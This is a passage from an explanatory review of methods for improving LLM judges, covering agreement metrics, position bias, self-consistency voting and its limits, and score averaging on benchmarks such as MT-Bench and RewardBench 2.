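# Self-consistency, multi-model debate and evaluation steps as ways to improve LLM judges

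## What an LLM judge does and how its quality is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, compare or check text. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on public leaderboards, to supply training signals for new models and to look for mistakes in model output. People can do the same work, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they only count the words a text shares with a reference text. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), this works badly for stories and instructions.

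Researchers have tried to reduce the mistakes LLM judges make without retraining the model, by asking the same judge repeatedly, bringing in other models, and writing more detailed instructions. Whether these methods help depends on the kind of mistake a judge makes and on how researchers measure improvement.

### Three forms of judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, opens with a typical case. Two chatbots were asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, kept repeating that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B, a version tuned for conversation, described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 was shown the whole exchange. It wrote that the first answer was repetitive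 and lacked clear examples, and it preferred the second. This preference is the judge's verdict, meaning its final output on one item.

A verdict can take several forms. In scoring, the judge sees one text and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, as in the bond example, it sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a yes/no judgment, it decides whether something is true of a single text. One template that Gu and colleagues reproduce is "Is the sentence supported by the article?" Error detection is also a yes/no judgment, in which the judge decides whether a single response contains an error.

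Judging ten chatbots in pairs takes 45 comparisons per question, while scoring them takes ten calls but may miss small differences. Pairwise comparison also lets the judge avoid deciding whether either answer is correct, since one of two wrong answers can still be better. Scores can easily be turned into preferences by picking the higher of two, or into yes-or-no verdicts by setting a cut-off, such as counting anything below 6 as faulty. The verdicts then depend heavily on the cut-off.

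The judge's verdict also depends on how the model generates text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model decodes greedily, and at 1 it draws tokens according to the computed probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can end in different verdicts.

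In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The order matters because a model cannot base a score on an explanation it has not yet written. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that moving the explanation before the score raised GPT-4's agreement with human labels from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%.

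### Agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers need items that people have already judged. Five collections recur in this literature:

- SummEval, by Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), contains summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems, with expert and crowd ratings from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.
- Topical-Chat is a collection of conversations between people; tests of judges use the ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, gathered for 360 responses on six qualities, such as naturalness and interest.
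- FairEval, by Wang and colleagues, contains 80 questions with answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, and three annotators' labels of win, tie or lose.
- MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, contains 80 two-turn questions and about 3,000 expert votes on pairs of model answers.
- RewardBench, by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, safety, mathematics and code.

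All five hold ratings or preferences; none has yes/no labels for errors in single responses, unlike ReaLMistake, a later benchmark for error detection.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the verdict matches the reference label. When the label is a human opinion, this share is called raw agreement. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of votes, slightly more than the 81% agreement between experts. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, respectively.

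Raw agreement flatters a judge when one label is common. Suppose two raters each call 90% of texts "good" and pick those texts at random. They will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters in the example agreed on 90% of texts, their kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44.

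Current judges score much lower when agreement is corrected for chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points lower than its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

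Chance agreement can explain only part of the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the raw figure excludes every item that people called a tie and the kappa figure apparently does not. On RewardBench, where people never labelled a pair as a tie, the average gap was only about 10 points. The 85% agreement on MT-Bench therefore applies to the easier items, those that people did not call a tie.

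Accuracy and kappa are poorly suited to scores on a scale because they treat a 4 in place of a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 in place of a 5. This is why Mehri and Eskenazi used correlation for their ratings. Two rank correlations are common, and both run from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Spearman's coefficient converts the scores into ranks and measures how closely the two sets of ranks follow a straight line. Kendall's is the share of all pairs of items that the judge and humans put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If people rank four texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the last two, five of the six pairs match. Kendall's coefficient is then (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, and Spearman's is 0.80.

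### Finding errors

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a judge detects errors in responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain an error. Recall is the share of faulty responses that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either one is low.

Take 100 responses, ten of them faulty, and three imaginary judges:

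| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 90% | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Flags 8, of which 4 are faulty | 90% | 0.39 | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Flags 30, of which 9 are faulty | 78% | 0.35 | 30% | 90% | 0.45 |

The useless judge has the same accuracy as the second judge and higher accuracy than the third, even though the third finds nine out of ten errors. The second and third judges have nearly the same F1 score, but which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

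A high correlation with human ratings is even weaker evidence of high recall. In a set of ten responses, for example, one might contain a factual error. People notice it and rank that response eighth, while the judge overlooks it, ranks the response fifth and otherwise copies the human order. Spearman's coefficient is then 0.93 and Kendall's is 0.87, which would count as excellent results, yet the judge has missed the only error. A judge can even reproduce the human order perfectly and flag nothing, if it scores every response above the cut-off.

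Real rating data is prone to this problem because the rated texts may contain few errors. In SummEval, 12 of the 17 systems with published expert ratings averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for factual consistency. This leaves few factual errors for a judge to detect, and on the broader criteria a judge can do well by recognising good structure and relevant content.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, whose preferences closely matched those of experts, often failed to detect errors in mathematics answers. They had it grade pairs of answers to ten questions, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. Some of these were basic problems that it could solve when asked separately, but the wrong answer misled it. Asking it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to six, and showing it a solution that it had produced beforehand, without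 seeing the answers, reduced them to three. The sample is tiny and the model dates from 2023, but the failures bear directly on whether a judge can detect errors.

Newer judges are much better at this, though unevenly. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons labelled for objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875, while Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, ranked 20th with a kappa of 0.283. On MT-Bench, all the judges scored between 0.376 and 0.511, so a test of preferences barely distinguished judges that differ widely on correctness.

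A judge's overall agreement with people can also be misleading when the judge is used for a narrower task. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) cites work by Landesberg in which overall agreement wrongly predicted how well a judge would pick the best of several answers.

### Random and repeated errors

None of these measures shows why a verdict was wrong. The judge may have sampled a bad line of reasoning by chance, in which case another run could well give the right verdict. Or it may give the same wrong verdict every time because it lacks knowledge or has a consistent bias. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes this distinction in its statistical model by treating every vote as the result of both evaluator bias and random noise.

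*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an LLM judge's verdicts vary between runs. For each of 29 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared the same pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs differed from the judge's most common verdict. The verdict never changed on around 30% of tasks, but on 28% of tasks more than a fifth of the runs differed from the most common verdict. Temperature 0 reduced the variation but did not remove it, because batching and rounding on the provider's servers can still change the output.

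These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, on which verdicts change easily. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the order, rather than chance, may have caused some of the changes.

LLM judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the two answers and asking again. When comparing answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on 37 of 80 questions and ChatGPT on 66, even though both were instructed not to let the order affect their judgment. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. Position bias does the most damage when the answers are close in quality. When Vicuna-13B was compared with the weaker Alpaca-13B, GPT-4 gave conflicting verdicts on only four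 questions.

A judge can therefore be very stable and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues compared position bias with test-retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same items again. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first-placed answer wins, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 0.5. Two judges had reliability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10. Qwen 3 8B was both the most repeatable judge in the study (0.992) and the most biased by position (0.192), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for reliability and 0.125 for bias.

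All these runs used temperature 0, which favours high reliability, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning. The exact values might differ under other settings. But repeating a question in the same order does nothing to change a position-biased judge's verdict.

Zheng and colleagues addressed position bias directly by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the two verdicts matched. Error detection has no comparable remedy, because a single response has no order to swap. If the judge model has learned a false statement as true, it will tend to accept that statement in every run.

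The three methods address different weaknesses. Self-consistency samples several reasoned answers from one model and keeps the most common final answer, which should cancel out random variation between runs. Panels and debates use several judges, in the hope that other models will not share one model's repeated errors, or that debate will correct them. Evaluation steps and checklists make the instructions more specific, because a judge given only a vague request for a verdict may apply inconsistent standards or miss the part of the text that contains the error.

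## Self-consistency: sampling many answers and taking the most common

Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) as a way to solve reasoning problems, with no judge involved. The method samples many lines of reasoning from the same model and takes the most common final answer. The usual approach at the time was chain-of-thought prompting with greedy decoding, which produces a single line of reasoning. An early mistake in that line usually makes the final answer wrong, and a second greedy run will mostly repeat it.

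### How the method works

The prompt starts with a few worked examples, each showing step-by-step reasoning followed by "The answer is" and the answer. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues wrote eight of these by hand. The model then answers the new question many times at a non-zero temperature (0.5 or 0.7 in their experiments), so the reasoning differs from run to run. A simple program extracts only what follows "The answer is" in each output, and the most common answer becomes the final answer.

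In one of their questions, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? Under greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. (The number in a model's name is usually its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.) One sampled output subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25.

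If m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns

argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i gave the answer a, and 0 if it did not. The sum is the number of votes for a, and argmax picks the answer with the most votes.

A model can reach the same answer through many reasoning paths, and its probability of giving that answer is the sum of the probabilities of those paths. Greedy decoding follows only one path, which may not end in the most probable answer. An answer's share of the votes across sampled paths estimates its probability, and the estimate improves with more samples.

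The model's most probable answer could still be wrong. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that it would be right more often because different valid solutions to a problem all end in the same answer, while faulty ones go wrong in different places and are less likely to agree. Self-consistency works best when many different wrong answers are possible, as in arithmetic. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so every mistaken run gives that same answer.

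Voting also doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the US, PaLM-540B correctly answered "no" in one sample by comparing two slightly inaccurate population figures.

### The 2022 results

Wang and colleagues tested UL2-20B, LaMDA-137B, PaLM-540B and two versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They drew 40 samples per question, averaged the results over 10 runs and compared them with greedy chain-of-thought answers. Self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy also rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra problems, and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the science questions of ARC-challenge. In most cases, the first 5 or 10 samples brought most of the gain.

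Weak models gained less. UL2-20B went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Voting can't help if the model never finds the answer, and UL2-20B stayed at 0% on a task of joining the last letters of four words.

Variety in the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the voting. LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one greedy answer. When the researchers shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and took a vote over the greedy answers, it scored 19.2%. Voting over 40 answers sampled from one prompt raised the score to 27.7%.

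Self-consistency also improved accuracy on yes/no questions, even though all wrong answers to such a question are the same. PaLM-540B rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, which asks questions like the one about Albany. The result on RTE is more relevant to judging, because the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, much as a judge decides whether an article supports a claim. PaLM-540B scored 84.8% on RTE when it answered directly, 79.1% with a single chain of thought, and 86.3% with self-consistency. Of the 7.2 points gained from voting, 5.7 therefore made up for the accuracy lost by using a chain of thought, and the improvement over a direct answer was 1.5 points.

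Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole output. When they normalized the probability for length, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain vote, because the normalized probabilities were so similar that the weights hardly changed the count. Without normalization it scored only 59.9%, probably because longer texts have much lower raw probabilities, so the shortest outputs dominated. The worst rule averaged the normalized weights of the samples behind each answer instead of summing them. It scored 22.1%, well below greedy decoding, because it ignored how often an answer came up, so an answer with one vote could beat an answer with thirty.

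### When a vote helps and when it hurts

The effect of voting is easiest to calculate for a question with two possible answers. Suppose each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of five samples is right if three, four or five of them are, which has the probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to 0.683 for p = 0.6, so voting helps, but only 0.163 for p = 0.3, so voting roughly halves the chance of a right answer. With more samples, the probability approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below.

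A real test contains both kinds of question. If p is 0.8 on 70% of the items and 0.3 on the other 30%, the accuracy of a majority vote is:

| Samples | Items with p = 0.8 | Items with p = 0.3 | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 70.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rises at first because the easier items improve quickly. Once nearly all of those are correct, the losses on the harder items outweigh the remaining gains on the easier ones. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions, among other tasks. They also derived a formula for the best number of samples in a mix of easier and harder items like this one, which gives about nine for these values.

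Single-sample accuracy does not determine how much voting will help. The mix above starts at 65%. So does a model with p = 0.65 on every item, but its accuracy rises to 76.5% with five votes and approaches 100% with more. A model that is always right on 65% of the items and always wrong on the rest stays at 65% however many votes are taken. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that for two-answer questions, accuracy with unlimited votes equals the share of items with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly one half.

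Liu also gives a test that needs only two samples per item and a set of items with known answers. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, three votes are guaranteed to beat one, apart from sampling error in the test. The test can miss cases where voting helps. In the 70/30 mix, the two shares are 35% and 17.5%, which just misses the condition, although three votes would add 4.2 points.

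With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than the most common wrong one. With enough samples, a right answer with 30% of the probability will win if the other 70% is spread evenly over seven wrong answers, and will lose if one wrong answer has 40%. Voting recovers the model's most common answer, right or wrong, so Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call it a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common value. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, they found that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of the problems, for both OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

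Average accuracy can hide much of this damage. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test of 198 four-option questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet overall accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting greatly raised the chance of a right answer on a minority of questions. Both models are small, and Llama-3-8B started barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so these are close to the worst conditions for voting.

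### Errors that repeat in every sample

Voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

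The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, tested on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent, so they made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The definition is strict, so it understates the problem for voting. An error that appears in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent, but a majority vote won't correct it. But these questions mostly test recall, and the pattern may differ for problems that take many steps.

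Tan and colleagues then tested whether various methods could tell wrong answers from right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method based on how much the samples differ in meaning scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, across four models and both sets of questions. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54. Some of this drop follows from the definition, because the researchers selected these errors for their lack of variation.

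Another way to detect errors is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". This method does not depend on repeated samples, but its AUROC was still 0.09 to 0.15 lower for self-consistent errors in all eight comparisons. A model that reliably gives a wrong answer also tends to accept that answer when it checks it. Different models often make different errors, which is one argument for using panels of models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

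Repeated errors also make agreement a poor measure of confidence. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right, and suggested using low agreement as a warning sign. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this on harder questions from GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics competition, using 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was always positive but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Shuffling the answer options showed that some of the agreement came from their order, so position bias can also produce a consensus.

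### Gains on reasoning models

Since 2022, developers have trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering without needing worked examples in the prompt. Self-consistency still improves them on difficult problems. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, compared the average accuracy of one sample with a vote over 512 samples on several open models. The results below include HMMT, another mathematics competition:

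| Model | Test | One sample | Vote over 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% |

The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so the 14-point gain is about four problems. Sampling many answers also takes a lot of compute. Raising Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra samples per question and 100 million extra tokens.

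Self-consistency can add little when a model is already close to perfect. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) reports that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, using about 15 times as many tokens. With 20 samples, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Loo had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so that model's choices may explain some of the irregularities in the results.

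*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) shows that reasoning models do not necessarily benefit less from voting than other models. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added an average of 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four others. But the reasoning models started much closer to 100%, and both groups gained about a quarter of the accuracy they were missing. On harder tests, the reasoning models gained more points than the others, with 9.2 against 4.7 on AIME and 5.3 against 3.5 on GPQA Diamond.

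Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five tests). For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This makes it harder for the correct answer to be the most common one. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy.

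Giving more weight to confident samples did not solve this. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. Fu and colleagues had some success with discarding samples. They kept only the 10% in which the model was most confident towards the end of its reasoning, then took a confidence-weighted vote among those. On HMMT, this raised DeepSeek-8B's score from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 92.9% to 88.9%.

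Better selection could fix only some of the majority vote's failures. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition problems and took 16 samples for each. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector would have failed in most of these cases.

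Ma and Zhang next drew eight more samples and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. A threshold of five or six changed few answers, and a threshold of seven or eight changed none. This worked better when the model wrote programs to solve the problem and they ran the code. Requiring at least six of eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 wrong answers per 100 cases and made no right answers wrong. More reasoning of the same kind mostly confirmed the first vote, while running the programs added a calculation that the model had not done itself.

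### The need for a fixed set of answers

Wang and colleagues state that self-consistency applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, such as numbers, option letters or yes and no. Even then, the vote-counting program has to count 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer. Two good summaries of an article will rarely have the same wording, so each summary would get only one vote.

Wang and colleagues thought the method could extend to open-ended text with a good measure of whether two outputs agree. Tan and colleagues needed such a measure to identify repeated errors, and treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. This is workable for short factual answers, but it is much less clear how to treat two long responses that agree on nine claims and differ on the tenth.

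An LLM judge's verdict meets the requirement because it is a score, a preference or a yes/no label, but the judge's explanation does not. If the verdict in three of five samples is "yes, the response contains an error", the majority vote is "yes", even if the three explanations each cite a different sentence and only one of those sentences is wrong.

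## Asking the same judge several times

Unlike the answers to most reasoning problems, scores have an order, but a majority vote doesn't use it. If five runs score a text 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the vote returns 4, while the mean, 4.4, also reflects the two higher scores.

### Vote, mean and expected score

The expected score captures the same information without repeated runs. When the judge is about to write its score, the model computes a probability p(s) for each possible score s. The expected score is the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities:

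E = Σₛ p(s) · s

If the judge writes its score immediately, one call is enough to calculate its average score from the token probabilities. When a provider does not reveal those probabilities, averaging many scores sampled at temperature 1 gives almost the same result. G-Eval (2023), for example, took 20 samples per score.

Suppose a judge scores two texts from 1 to 5 with these probabilities:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Expected score |
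|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4.2 |
| Text B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3.8 |

The most probable score is 4 for both texts, so a vote over enough samples ends in a tie, but A has the higher expected score. With one sampled score per text, A wins 45% of comparisons, B wins 13%, and 42% are ties. With the mean of eight scores per text, A wins 87%, B wins 6%, and 7% are ties.

Averaging helps less when the verdict is yes or no. If "error" counts as 1 and "no error" as 0, the expected score is the probability of "error", and a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same verdict as a majority vote over many samples. The mean only makes a difference if the developer moves the cut-off. Suppose a judge reports an error in 30% of its runs on a faulty response and in 5% of its runs on a sound one. A majority vote over five runs would flag the faulty response only 16% of the time. Flagging a response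 when any of the five runs reports an error would catch the faulty one 83% of the time, but would also flag the sound one 23% of the time.

### The mean against the most probable score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's score probabilities with the mode, the score that greedy decoding returns. The mean did better in every setting they tested. One likely reason is that modes are whole numbers on a short scale and often tie, while means rarely do.

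They also found that chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the distribution. A judge that has just written that a summary invents a date will put nearly all its probability on a low score. It may still be uncertain, but the uncertainty now lies in which line of reasoning it happens to sample. The overall probability of a score is

p(s) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(s | r)

where r is a line of reasoning and p(s | r) is the probability of the score after that reasoning. Token probabilities from a single run give only p(s | r) for one r. Estimating the whole distribution takes several reasoned runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test the mean of many such runs, so their finding applies only to probabilities read after one line of reasoning.

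### Repeated yes/no verdicts

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with the same prompts and settings. One test used SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, a task close to error detection.

They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can handle more than two runs. By convention, 0.8 or above counts as good agreement. They measured correctness with balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones.

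| Judge | Self-agreement | One run | Vote of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The vote added between 1.2 and 2.5 points, far less than the 20-point gap between the weakest and strongest judges. There is only weak evidence for Haldar and Hockenmaier's other conclusion, that switching off sampling harms performance. The losses were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs of the same judge. Without sampling, a judge seems to be about as accurate as in a single run with sampling, but it does not get the benefit of a vote.

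Self-agreement was lower on MT-Bench, at 0.27 to 0.56. Qwen3-32B, the most stable of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons.

Other judges hardly ever change their verdicts, so voting can correct little. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested this at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. The judges read short chats with high-school students and decided whether each student had shown that they understood a particular mathematical point. There were 2,100 of these yes/no decisions, with labels from three human raters. The judges were GPT-5.4, its smaller Mini and Nano versions, and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning off or at its minimum.

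The judges' chance-corrected agreement with their own repeated answers was between 0.89 and 0.97. Using seven votes instead of one raised their kappa with the human labels by only 0.007 to 0.013, which was not statistically significant. The questions were narrow and the prompt limited the explanation to 25 words, which probably left little room for the runs to differ.

In Frohn's results, a single run of GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.750 at temperature 1 but only 0.564 at temperature 0. This is hard to explain, because its runs at temperature 1 agreed so closely that greedy decoding should have given mostly the same verdicts. The full GPT-5.4 showed no such drop.

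### Averaging scores on RewardBench 2

Averaging brought much larger gains in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), which tested it on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each example had one good answer and three worse ones. The judge wrote a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer separately. It got an example right only if the good answer scored higher than all three others. All runs had built-in reasoning switched off, and the main experiments used temperature 1.

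Lail and Markham tried four techniques:

- averaging eight scores for each answer
- adding a one-sentence criterion for the type of task, which for mathematics told the judge to check the reasoning and the final answer
- showing the judge another answer with its score, as a reference point
- scoring with a small model and relying on a larger one where the small model's scores varied

Their best result was 85.8%, which they describe as 13.5 points above baseline. But this compares two different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% with eight samples and a criterion, while the score 13.5 points lower, 72.3%, belongs to a single call to Claude Sonnet 4.6. With eight samples and no criterion, Haiku scored 84.8%, so the criterion contributed one point. The results for GPT-5.4 separate the two techniques more clearly:

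| GPT-5.4 | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 1.0 |
| One call, criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| Eight samples | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 5.0 |
| Eight samples, criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 5.3 |

Averaging added 9.8 points. The criterion added 3.0 points to a single call and 2.1 points to the average of eight.

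The wrong-answer column is 100% minus the reported accuracy and tie rate, and it shows that averaging helped mainly by breaking ties. Ties fell by 15.9 points, of which 9.8 went to the right answer and 6.1 to a wrong one. That is about 62% right, compared with at most 50% for choosing at random. Lail and Markham attribute the improvement to less noise rather than better judgment. Error detection has no tied scores to separate, so this result gives little reason to expect a similar gain there.

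The criterion did not help every model. In single calls, it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics by 12 points. But with eight samples, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on mathematics from 89.0% to 75.3%, a drop of about 25 of the 183 problems. Lail and Markham fixed the wording before collecting any data, so they did not choose it to suit one model.

The other two techniques added little. A reference example improved single calls by one or two points, but added only 0.2 points to the average of eight samples. Blending the scores of a small and a large model gave 80.2% on held-out examples, slightly less than eight samples from the large model alone. Eight samples with the criterion gave 83.6% without a reference example and 82.6% with one.

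Averaging eight samples helped smaller models more, adding 14.4 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 19.1 for Nano. Mini with eight samples and a criterion reached 81.5%, the same as the full model with eight samples, at about a quarter of the cost. Three samples gave about 70% of the gain from eight. Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once per request, however many outputs it returns.

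### Rewording the prompt

All these repeated runs use the same prompt, which the developer could have worded in many other ways. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters. They took judge prompts from earlier work and had a model write four new versions of each. In one new version, for example, the question of whether a response is understandable became whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Human annotators generally rated the versions as describing the same task. Five models then judged texts from 12 datasets at a temperature close to 0.

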